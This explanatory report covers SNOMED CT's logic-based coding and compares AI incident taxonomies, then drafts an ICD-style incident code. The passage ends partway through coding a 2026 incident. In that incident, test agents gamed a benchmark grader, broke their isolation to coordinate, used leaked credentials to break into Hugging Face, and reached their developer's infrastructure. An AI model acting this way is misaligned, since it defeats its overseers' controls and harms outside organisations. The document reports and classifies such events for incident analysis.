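- The colon separates the main idea, or *focus concept*, from the details that narrow it down.
- The equals sign joins an attribute to its value.
- The comma separates one attribute and its value from the next.
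- The braces show which attributes belong together.

The braces matter most when a patient has more than one problem. Without them, an expression for a broken tibia and a cut hand would contain two sites and two changes in structure, and a program couldn't determine whether the tibia or the hand was broken.

Coders can also use round brackets to add detail to a value. The expression for a history of emergency appendix surgery starts with "history of surgery" and gives the associated procedure as (appendectomy : priority = emergency). The brackets apply "emergency" to the operation rather than to the history.

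SNOMED International forbids some arrangements that a person could understand just as well. For example, a coder can't start with the fracture and then give the tibia as its finding site. If these arrangements were allowed, one broken leg could again have several codings that a program would treat as different.

A coder has little reason to build an expression for a fracture of the tibia, because the ready-made concept is shorter. Building one is more useful when SNOMED CT has no ready-made concept. It has none for intolerance to histamine, so a coder writes "intolerance to substance" and adds "associated with = histamine".

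### How a program compares two expressions

The program that compares expressions is called a *reasoner*. It uses a *description logic*, a form of logic with a limited vocabulary. Full logic could express more, but Schulz and colleagues note that it would take too much computing for a system of this size.

What the reasoner can infer depends on whether a definition is complete. SNOMED International's *Expression Syntax* marks this with a symbol in front of the expression. The symbol === means that the expression defines the concept fully, so anything that fits the expression is an instance of the concept. The symbol <<< means that the concept is only a kind of what the expression describes, so something could fit the expression without being an instance of the concept.

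The concept "fracture of bone", 125605004, has bone structure as its site and fracture as its morphology. Suppose the reasoner has to find out whether the tibia expression is a kind of fracture of bone. The logic amounts to four steps:

1. Compare the focus concepts. Both are "disease", so the tibia expression passes.
2. Take each attribute in the definition of "fracture of bone" and look for it in the tibia expression, with the same value or a narrower one. The morphology is the same. The site is narrower, because "is a" links lead from the tibia to bone structure.
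3. Check that the matching values belong to the same group. The tibia and the fracture are inside one pair of braces, so they do.
4. Check that the definition of "fracture of bone" is complete. If it is, anything that passes the other steps is a fracture of bone, including the tibia expression.

The reasoner then reverses the comparison, which fails at step 2 because bone structure is not a kind of tibia. The tibia expression is therefore narrower than "fracture of bone". By the same steps, an expression with "spiral fracture" as its morphology would be narrower still.

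Two expressions mean the same if each is a kind of the other. Suppose one hospital records 31978002, the code for "fracture of tibia", and another records "fracture of bone" with the tibia as its finding site. The reasoner replaces each concept with its definition. "Fracture of bone" becomes a disease with a fracture in a bone structure, which the added finding site narrows to the tibia. "Fracture of tibia" becomes a disease with a fracture in the tibia. Each expression is therefore a kind of the other, so a search for either will find both hospitals' patients.

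SNOMED International gives a similar example from surgery. "Laparoscopic emergency appendectomy" has its own number, but a coder can also record "laparoscopic appendectomy" and add "priority = emergency". A search for any procedure whose priority is emergency will find both, without anyone having to list the operations in advance.

SNOMED CT solves the old appendicitis problem in largely the same way. In Find-A-Code's *Appendicitis 74400008*, the current definition has an inflammatory change as its morphology and the appendix as its site. This links the disease term to its parts, as Cimino wanted, and lets a program find appendicitis in a search for inflammations or for diseases of the appendix.

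### Normal forms

Two people can write the same expression in a different order or with different amounts of detail, so software converts expressions to standard versions, or *normal forms*, before it compares them. Spackman (2001), in *Normal forms for description logic expressions of clinical concepts in SNOMED RT*, dealt with such forms when the logic was new. SNOMED International's *Expression Forms* now distinguishes three versions of an expression:

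- The *close-to-user form* is what the clinician entered, with nothing from the reasoner added.
- The *classifiable form* is a version that obeys all the rules, so that the reasoner can process it.
- The *necessary normal form* is the reasoner's output. It includes everything that must be true of the expression, without repetition, and searches use this version.

SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Postcoordination Guide* shows why the clinician's version may need to be converted to a stricter form. A clinician can record pain in the left arm as "pain in upper limb" with "laterality = left". But "left" describes the arm, so the strict form has to attach it to the arm rather than the pain. The guide requires that the conversion leave the intended meaning unchanged. It recommends automatic conversion only for certain known patterns, because there is no agreed logic yet for harder cases.

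Software can also write any of the three versions in a *canonical form*, which has a fixed order and as few optional characters as possible, so the same expression always produces the same string. This removes differences in layout but not in wording. The strings for "fracture of tibia" and for "fracture of bone" with the tibia as its site would still differ, and matching them would require the reasoner.

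The clinician's version never changes, but the other two can change when SNOMED International publishes a new release, so hospitals have to store which release they used.

### What the reasoner cannot repair

The reasoner can use only the definitions it has. Schulz and colleagues cite an estimate that half of SNOMED CT's concepts had nothing in their definitions to distinguish them from their broader concepts. One example they give is "cessation of sedation", which had no link to "sedation". If a coder built the same meaning from parts, the reasoner couldn't match it to the existing concept. The estimate is from 2008 or earlier, so the share may have changed, but the limitation applies to any concept without a complete definition.

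Gaps in the rules cause other errors. In 2008 a coder could take the concept "severe asthma" and add "severity = mild". The rules allowed any severity value for asthma, and the definition of "severe asthma" didn't use the "severity" attribute, so the reasoner could not infer that the asthma was already severe. Software that fills in codes from a form might miss this contradiction, which a person would notice at once.

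The reasoner also accepts incorrect links. SNOMED CT listed "bacterium" as a kind of "infectious agent", although not all bacteria cause infections. The reasoner can detect such a mistake only if it leads to a contradiction. Schulz and colleagues give an example of four statements that together form a contradiction: mammals are multicellular, humans are mammals, a human zygote (a fertilised egg) is a human, and a zygote is a single cell. Even then, a person has to decide which statement to change.

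Some concepts, such as "newly diagnosed diabetes" and "neoplasm, uncertain whether benign or malignant", mix facts about a disease with facts about what the doctor knows. A doctor's uncertainty about a tumour doesn't make it a different kind of tumour, but a reasoner will classify it as one. Schulz and colleagues recommend keeping the two kinds of information apart. SNOMED CT's limited logic also can't properly express "without", as in "concussion without loss of consciousness".

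The reasoner also can't make a diagnosis. *Clinical Terminology* (Rector, 1999) distinguishes conclusions that follow from the meaning of a term from those that need medical judgement. A program can conclude from "this patient has diabetes" that the patient has an endocrine disease, because diabetes is defined as one. Repeated abnormal glucose tests may also show that the patient has diabetes, but drawing that conclusion takes medical judgement. If a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis, the reasoner will still draw the conclusions that follow from it, even though the patient doesn't have the disease.

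People still have to do much of the checking. Coiera reports that a review of 1,890 descriptions from the initial merger that produced SNOMED CT found 43% of the terms redundant. Many were in both of the original vocabularies, but others were vague, ambiguous or wrongly linked. Software identified many of the problem terms, but people had to find and discuss many others.

It's also unclear how much the logic has helped patients. Cornet and de Keizer reviewed 250 papers on SNOMED and its predecessor, and 129 included some kind of evaluation. Of those, 104 evaluated whether the system worked technically and only 25 evaluated whether it helped. But their search ended in June 2006, when the logic was still new, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that it failed.

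### Conditions for building descriptions from parts

SNOMED's history suggests four conditions that a system has to meet if people are to build comparable descriptions from parts:

1. Everyone takes the parts from the same agreed lists. In medicine these include anatomy, organisms and tissue changes, and SNOMED's developers could borrow much of the content from older sciences. For example, SNOMED International's editorial guidance gives "respiratory tract" the same meaning as *apparatus respiratorius* in the Nomina Anatomica, an international list of anatomical names.
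2. Each attribute keeps its meaning whatever values the coder chooses for the others. "Finding site" gives the place of the disease whether the disease is a fracture or an infection. The old function axis failed this condition, because a term from it could be a symptom in one description and a cause in another.
3. Rules determine which combinations are legal and how to arrange them. The choice of one value may limit the choice of another, as it should with "severe asthma" and "mild", but the rules have to say so.
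4. Each concept has a definition that makes clear when it applies. The definition has to separate the concept from similar ones, which the old entries for anthrax and whooping cough didn't do. Basic parts such as "fracture" can't be broken down further, so they need a written explanation that people can apply to a case.

A system can fall short of these conditions and still be useful, as SNOMED CT does, but some failures are easier to fix than others. If definitions are incomplete, people can look for duplicates by hand or list them in tables like WHO's. If a rule is missing, somebody can add it and search existing records for combinations that break it. But if an attribute meant different things in different records, nobody can repair those records from the codes alone, because the codes don't show which meaning the coder intended.

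## How are AI incidents classified today?

Researchers, governments and companies have produced many sets of categories for AI incidents, but none has the standing of ICD-11 or SNOMED CT. Sidhu and colleagues divide the main ones into those that classify the harm and those that classify its cause. Reporting forms and laws also use other criteria, such as how serious the incident was.

### What harm did it do?

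The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has a scheme for classifying harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets four conditions for an AI harm: an AI system, an entity such as a person or company, harm or potential harm to that entity, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

An AI system is directly linked to a harm if the harm would not have happened without the system, or if the system had behaved differently. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. That crash doesn't count, even though AI drove the train. The self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 does count, because its AI model struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians.

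CSET separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as bias or loss of privacy. Its annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

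CSET's version for the AI Incident Database also records whether tangible harm happened. Suppose low sun prevents a self-driving car from detecting a red light. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way, it is a near miss. If the crossing is empty, it is a "harm issue", because the same fault could hurt someone later. The OECD would presumably call both harmless outcomes hazards, so an analyst could convert CSET's categories into the OECD's, but not the other way round.

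This version covers only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as hate speech, unequal treatment of protected groups, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase expect other organisations to make their own versions and want each to document its definitions so that analysts can tell which data are comparable. They left severity for future work.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has a broader scheme, the *domain taxonomy* in its AI Risk Repository, a collection of published AI risks. Sidhu and colleagues say it has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* gives 23 subdomains, presumably from an earlier version, so anyone who combines data from the two would need to know which version each coder used. Sidhu and colleagues call the taxonomy harm-oriented, but it includes malicious use and human-computer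 interaction, which are ways that harm comes about rather than kinds of harm.

### How did it go wrong?

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy is meant to explain incidents. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, demonstrate it on a case where Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". They give the incident labels on three axes:

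| Axis | Labels for the Facebook case |
|---|---|
| Goal of the system | Translation |
| Methods and technologies | Neural network; distributional learning |
| Technical causes of failure | Distributional bias; limited training data |

News reports usually describe a system's goal but seldom its design. An annotator therefore looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal and uses them, along with expert knowledge, to infer the likely technology and cause. The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential".

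GMF has no fixed list of answers. Annotators can add labels as they need them, and the labels have no hierarchy. This makes the taxonomy easy to extend, but it has also let different kinds of answer onto the same axis. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists these among the most common "known" technical failures:

- "generalization failure" (68 incidents), which is a way for a system to go wrong
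- "lack of transparency" (42 incidents), which is a property of the system
- "misinformation generation hazard" (36 incidents), which is a harm that might follow

SNOMED's old function axis had the same defect, since a term from it could be a symptom or a cause.

MIT's *causal taxonomy* offers far fewer answers. A coder records the entity responsible (human, AI or other), the intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and the timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). There are only 27 possible combinations, yet the Hugging Face break-in is still hard to place. Intent is unclear because the models deliberately looked for the test answers, but OpenAI didn't intend them to break in. Either answer about timing is defensible because the models were being tested, but only one of them was unreleased. MIT designed the taxonomy for risks, which usually lack such complicating details.

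Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, worked from incidents instead. They took 499 cases involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository called AIAAIC. Two of the researchers practised on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently, and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. The result was a list of 41 harms in 12 categories and a list of 14 failure modes in four groups:

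| Group | Incidents | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection and use of data (86) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |

Coders could assign each incident up to two harms and any number of failure modes. When somebody presented material in court that a chatbot had made up, for example, they recorded both "hallucination" and "improper use", because the harm required both the chatbot's error and the user's failure to check it. The counts for the 14 modes add up to 557, so counting every recorded mode as a separate incident would overstate the number of incidents by about 12%.

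Li and colleagues use "failure mode" more broadly than an engineer might. Their failure modes include "poor quality training data", which is a cause of failure, and "malicious use", where the system may have worked exactly as its developer intended. They also assumed the worst when a report left the outcome unclear, so some of the harms they coded may not have happened. In one case, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded this as if it had been the wrong decision. CSET's harm events include only harm that definitely occurred, so the two sets of totals aren't comparable.

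None of the 14 modes obviously fits the Hugging Face break-in either. "Malicious use" requires a bad actor, and "failure of safety guardrails" is misleading because OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals on purpose.

### The OECD's common form

The OECD has designed a form that covers both the harm and its explanation. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal for product recalls. They kept the ten criteria that at least three sources shared and added 19 more to cover important information those ten missed.

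Only seven of the resulting 29 criteria are mandatory. Four of them are the title, the description, supporting material and details of the person reporting. The other three have lists of suggested answers, each with an "other" option:

- *Link between the system and the incident*: direct cause; contributing factor; failure to act; overreliance or intentional misuse; human error; failure to comply with the law
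- *Severity*: hazard; serious hazard; incident; serious incident; disaster
- *Harm type*: physical; psychological; reputational; economic or property; environmental; public interest or critical infrastructure; human or fundamental rights

The name of the AI system is optional, so Hugging Face could have completed this form on 16 July without knowing whose models had broken in. But the date and country are optional too, and a report that lacks all three would be hard to match with another report of the same event.

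The two companies' accounts would have differed even if they had used the form. Hugging Face thought it was dealing with an attacker, so it would probably have chosen "intentional misuse". OpenAI would more likely have chosen "direct cause", "human error" or both. The companies could still have agreed on the type of harm, which their actual announcements don't allow.

Reporters can choose several answers for the link, the harm and the severity. Only two of the 29 criteria limit them to one answer from a list: how widely the system was deployed and how autonomous it was. The form is therefore better for describing incidents than for counting each one once. It also has no list of failure modes, so a reporter can tick a box linking the incident to the AI model but has to explain the link in a short free-text answer.

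The OECD collects AI incidents from the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, then fill in details such as harm type and severity. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. OpenAI's admission came five days after Hugging Face's notice, so the monitor could have counted the break-in twice unless its check for similar incidents caught the duplicate.

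### Categories fixed by law

Laws use narrower categories because they have to determine what a company must report. The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
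- serious harm to property or the environment

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on its category. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for anything else.

The European Commission's draft template for these reports is less specific about the failure. It identifies the product by details such as its serial number and software version, but covers the failure with the open questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" The company can leave the definitive cause for its final report. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the dates are also ambiguous, since the "end date" could be when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped.

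These reporting duties apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those in critical infrastructure. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Compulsory reports on these systems are therefore probably at least a year away. The Commission has a separate template for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

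California's law, SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, which are the most advanced general-purpose ones. Its term is *critical safety incident*, which means any of these:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
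- some cases where a model deceives its developer, even if nobody is hurt

Developers have 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Hugging Face break-in probably wouldn't qualify, since there is no sign that it injured anyone. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover the recent incidents with OpenAI's agents.

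New York has adopted California's definition. An earlier version of its bill had thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The change should let analysts combine reports from the two states, if officials interpret the definition the same way.

Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that a 2023 Chinese regulation requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government. That category depends on what a model produces rather than on whether anyone is harmed, so a chatbot's answer could be reportable in China without counting as an incident elsewhere.

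### What developers publish

Most of what AI developers disclose falls outside these laws. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, along with a voluntary framework for disclosing such cases. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* calls them "misalignment", which generally means that a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. Journalists called the same six cases "safety incidents" (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) and "agents going rogue" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

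A month later, OpenAI disclosed four more cases involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company flagged two as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they occurred. California's legal definition of a "critical safety incident" usually requires death or injury, so readers can't tell from OpenAI's label whether either case met it.

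Shortly before OpenAI released the framework, it wrote on X that it was "past time" to define when and how to share such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. But a standard for when to disclose wouldn't by itself give companies the same categories. Sidhu and colleagues found in July that the AI field had no standardised classification of incidents, and there is little sign that the companies' later reports share one.

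After Anthropic admitted that its models, like OpenAI's, had escaped from a test environment, both companies published detailed reports. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both mostly blamed small operational mistakes that gave models access to the internet, and tasks so difficult that the models resorted to cheating. Somebody had to read both reports and judge that the companies were describing the same problems. If the reports had used a shared list of causes, anyone could have found the match by searching for two codes.

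### Which questions the schemes share

The table compares the schemes on six axes. "Certainty" means a marker of how sure the coder is about an answer.

| Scheme | System | Cause | Failure mode | Harm | Severity | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, database version | Yes | No | No | Fixed list | Planned | No |
| GMF | Goal and technology | Open labels | Mixed with causes | No | No | Known or potential |
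| MIT causal and domain | No | Entity, intent, timing | Mixed with harms | 7 domains | No | No |
| OECD form | Name, version, task, autonomy | 6 kinds of link | Free text | 7 types | 5 levels | No |
| Li and colleagues | Type of output | Mixed with failure modes | 14 modes | 41 harms | No | No |
| EU serious incident | Product details | Free text | Free text | 4 categories | Minimum only | No |
| California and New York | Frontier models only | No | A few, such as loss of control | Mostly death or injury | Minimum only | No |

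Harm is the most widely shared axis, missing only from GMF, but the lists of harms don't match. The most common harm in Li and colleagues' data is impersonation or identity theft, with 108 cases. The OECD's list has no such type, so a reporter would have to choose between reputational, economic and psychological harm, or tick several. CSET's list for the AI Incident Database would include the cases where somebody lost money under financial loss, and might omit some of the others. Anyone who wanted a combined total for impersonation would have to reread the original reports.

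The OECD's form is the only one of these schemes with a severity scale, and that scale combines whether harm happened with how bad it was or could have been. If the scale is read as a ranking, any "incident" sits above any "serious hazard", so a chatbot that cost one customer a small refund would rank above a fault that nearly blacked out a city. ICD-11 avoids this problem by giving events that caused no harm their own codes.

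Existing classification systems cover failure modes and certainty least. Li and colleagues provide the only long fixed list of failure modes, and it also includes causes and misuse. Only GMF lets coders mark how sure they are. These gaps matter most when two companies describe the same event differently, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did, because each may know only part of what happened.

### One taxonomy or several?

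The AI Incident Database hosts CSET's taxonomy, GMF and both of MIT's instead of choosing one, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Each contributing organisation is responsible for its own taxonomy.

The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) requires a new taxonomy to define its categories clearly enough to settle disputes, give each one a unique identifier, and avoid substantially duplicating existing taxonomies. Ideally, analysts should also be able to map the categories onto those of other major taxonomies. Most of these standards would be familiar to the people who maintain ICD-11. The main weakness is coverage, because no taxonomy yet applies to the whole database, according to Sidhu and colleagues. An analyst who wants to compare harms with causes can use only the incidents labeled for both.

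Sidhu and colleagues defend using several taxonomies, but not several definitions. A legal definition determines what a company has to report, so when definitions conflict, a near miss, for example, may be reportable in one place and not in another. Governments will eventually have to resolve the friction this causes. Taxonomies create no such obligations, and they can describe different aspects of the same event. A database can record the cause with GMF and the harm with CSET without contradiction.

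Agarwal and Nene (2025) argue for a single standard in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*. They compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and found the two databases' fields incompatible. AIAAIC had no field for the affected parties, while the AI Incident Database had none for the sector or the system's purpose. Neither had fields for severity, cause or software version. The databases also differed in what they included. AIAAIC listed smog from the gas turbines at a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI, which Agarwal and Nene say is not an AI incident because no AI application caused it. Li and colleagues, however, count pollution among the harms of generative AI.

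Agarwal and Nene propose 30 standard fields to replace this patchwork. Their criticism of the AI Incident Database is partly unfair, since GMF does record causes, but it holds for all the incidents that nobody has labelled with GMF. A more serious problem is that the information needed to fill the new fields is often missing. Pittaras and McGregor observe that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident, and developers rarely publish technical details. If volunteers keep working from news reports, many of the new fields will stay empty. Agarwal and Nene also report no test of their fields on real incidents.

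Perset and colleagues also think countries should align their reporting before they set up national schemes, because doing it afterwards would be costly and inefficient. However, their form is only a common core, and authorities can add questions or make more of them mandatory.

The two sides partly agree. Agarwal and Nene want the same 30 fields everywhere, but they also propose a special taxonomy for telecoms, energy and similar infrastructure, because general categories would miss important details there. In that taxonomy, "critical" severity means something like a nationwide outage, while OpenAI and California use the word differently. On the other side, Sidhu and colleagues say that analysing trends across many incidents requires a common taxonomy.

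Their defence of several taxonomies works best where each one covers a different question, as GMF and CSET do. It is much weaker for harm, where CSET, MIT, the OECD and Li and colleagues categorise nearly the same thing in different ways. Four lists of harms add some detail, but they prevent anyone from adding up the totals. One agreed list for each question would solve that problem, and specialists could still add narrower categories beneath it. An energy regulator could then record which part of a grid had failed, and its cases would still count towards the total for critical infrastructure.

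## What would an ICD-style code for an AI incident look like?

The draft code below follows ICD-11's three-part model for harm from health care. No organisation uses it, and nobody has tested it. It is meant to illustrate which parts of coding an AI incident are easy and which are hard.

### The draft code

The core of the code lists the model's three parts in a fixed order: the harm, the source (ICD-11's "cause") and the failure mode. Extensions add detail. As in ICD-11, a slash separates the core parts, and an ampersand attaches an extension to the part it describes.

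| Axis | Sample values | Where the list could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (H, or N for a near miss) | 1 physical; 2 psychological; 3 economic or property; 4 reputational; 5 public interest or critical infrastructure; 6 human or fundamental rights | OECD form |
| Source (S) | 1 system that answers people; 2 single agent; 3 group of agents; 4 system that controls a machine; 5 person misusing an AI system | New |
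| Failure mode (F) | 1 false or misleading output; 2 gaming a test; 3 unauthorised access; 4 failed isolation; 5 harm while working as intended | Mostly new |
| System and version (M) | 1 released model; 2 unreleased model; 3 product built on another company's model; 4 system built for one purpose; then the name and version | Developers' own names; new classes |
| Setting (I) | 5110 passenger air transport; 6311 data processing and hosting; 7210 research in science and engineering; 8610 hospitals | UN industry codes |
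| Autonomy (A) | 1 only gives information; 2 acts after a person approves; 3 acts while a person watches; 4 acts with nobody watching | OECD form, adapted |
| Severity (V) | 1 low; 2 moderate; 3 high; 4 critical | Existing names, new thresholds |
| Detection (D) | 1 complaint by the victim; 2 victim's monitoring; 3 developer's monitoring; 4 outside researchers; 5 journalists or officials | New |
| Certainty (small letter after a code) | e established by an independent body; p stated by a party involved; i inferred by the coder; d disputed | GMF's "known" and "potential", expanded |

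Every axis except certainty also has ICD-11's two residual answers, Y for "other specified" and Z for "unspecified".

The draft code differs from ICD-11 in a few ways. Each string of codes starts with an incident number, which several strings can share. Coders must enter a value for every axis, even if that value is Z, and there are no ready-made combinations. A near miss has the same number as the harm it nearly caused, so H1 is an injury and N1 is a narrowly avoided injury.

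The easiest list to borrow is the one for industries. The United Nations publishes the International Standard Industrial Classification (ISIC), which has definitions and examples for each category. The EU's list of industries derives from it. With ISIC codes, a regulator could compare the number of AI incidents in an industry with the number of people who work there. The ISIC codes in the table come from the fourth revision. There is now a fifth, so coders would have to record which revision they used.

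Severity is harder to borrow. Agarwal and Nene have four levels, but they define them for networks, so "low" means something like a brief slowdown in service. That doesn't help with a customer who loses money. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of cases where AI agents misbehaved, grades overreach and deception in four tiers, according to how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. An agent can reach the top tier without hurting anyone, so this is a scale for behaviour rather than harm. The draft code grades only the harm:

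- V1 is a loss that the victim can easily recover from.
- V2 is a loss that takes substantial work to repair.
- V3 is lasting harm to a person or organisation.
- V4 is death, or lasting harm on a large scale.

Sources and most failure modes would need new definitions. F1 could use MIT's category for false or misleading information, and F5 corresponds to ICD-11's "harm despite a correct dose".

### An airline chatbot misstates a refund rule

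Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. It also linked to the airline's policy, which didn't allow claims after travel.

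Moffatt paid CA$1,630.36 for flights both ways and applied for the reduction on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline and Moffatt couldn't agree on a refund.

The dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, the difference between the price of the flights and the estimated price with bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

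The AI Incident Database has already numbered this case 639, so the draft code can use that number:

```
639: H3e&V1e / S1e&MZ&I5110e&A1e / F1e&D1e
```

| Code | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| H3e | Economic harm | The tribunal calculated the loss |
| V1e | Low severity | A modest payment made up for it |
| S1e | System that answers people | Both sides accepted that Moffatt wasn't chatting with an employee |
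| MZ | System unspecified | Air Canada didn't describe its chatbot |
| I5110e | Passenger air transport | Air Canada is an airline |
| A1e | Only gives information | Moffatt booked the flights |
| F1e | False or misleading output | The answer contradicted the airline's policy |
| D1e | Complaint by the victim | Moffatt asked for a refund |

Most coders would probably agree on these answers. The least certain point is whether this was an AI incident at all. The conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot may have been following a script. The tribunal didn't need to find out, because the airline was responsible either way. A strict coder could leave the case out until someone replaced MZ with a more specific code.

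Existing databases describe the case similarly. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 639* uses MIT's taxonomy to classify the case as false or misleading information that an AI system produced unintentionally after deployment. The OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024) lists economic and reputational harm in the travel industry. The draft code omits reputational harm because the airline's bad publicity came from the dispute rather than directly from the chatbot's answer.

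The databases give different dates, however. The AI Incident Database uses the day of the conversation in November 2022, while the OECD's entry uses the day after the ruling in February 2024. The same error would therefore appear in the totals for two different years. The draft code would need a rule for which date to use, and the date of the failure is the better choice because court cases can take years.

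### The July 2026 break-in

The fullest outside account of the Hugging Face break-in is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI also published its own technical report.

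From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. It reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

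OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but on 8 July some of them began leaving messages on an internal service for downloading software. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings that would prove they had completed their tasks. They didn't simply submit the strings, because they had read the paper about ExploitGym and expected a grader to check how they had obtained them. But OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so METR concludes that the agents could have cheated successfully without leaving the test environment.

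Instead, hundreds of agents worked together on ways to fool the grader. Some of them looked for clues on Hugging Face, which hosted material from similar tests. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents broke into the company's production systems. About 700 agents joined in. They gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

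Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, when its investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

### One incident or many?

Before choosing any codes, the coder has to decide where the incident starts and ends. In May, during training, agents had already used the same internal service to exchange notes. In late June, agents took control of the service, and their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. On 19 July, after the break-in, agents gained high-level access to OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

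OpenAI describes the activity against its own infrastructure as separate from the attack on Hugging Face because it didn't contribute to that attack. But some of the agents on 19 July used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. Two careful coders could therefore disagree about whether 19 July was a new incident, as OpenAI's description suggests, or a continuation.

The same problem arises with the victims. The agents launched part of the attack from an account belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls this a "second" incident in its headline, although it was a step in the attack on Hugging Face.

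The answer varies between existing databases. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* treats the break-in as one incident and dates it 11 July. The OECD's automated monitor has at least eight entries for it. The earliest, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is from 20 July, before the public knew of OpenAI's involvement, and the latest of the eight is from 27 August.

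The monitor also combines separate events into one entry. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) covers both the break-in and events involving Meta's and Anthropic's models. Anyone counting the monitor's entries would therefore count the break-in many times and miss several other events.

The draft code could give two events the same number if the later one relied on access gained in the earlier one. Modal's customer would then get a second string under number 1604, because the agents used the customer's account against Hugging Face. The events of 19 July would probably get a third string, contrary to OpenAI's description. A different rule, such as one number per victim, would be just as easy to apply but would give a different total.

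### Coding the rest of the break-in

The string for Hugging Face could look like this:

```
1604: H3p&V2i&I6311p
    / S3e&M2e&M1e(GPT-5.6 Sol)&I7210p&A4e
    / F3e&D2p + F4p + F2e + FYd
```

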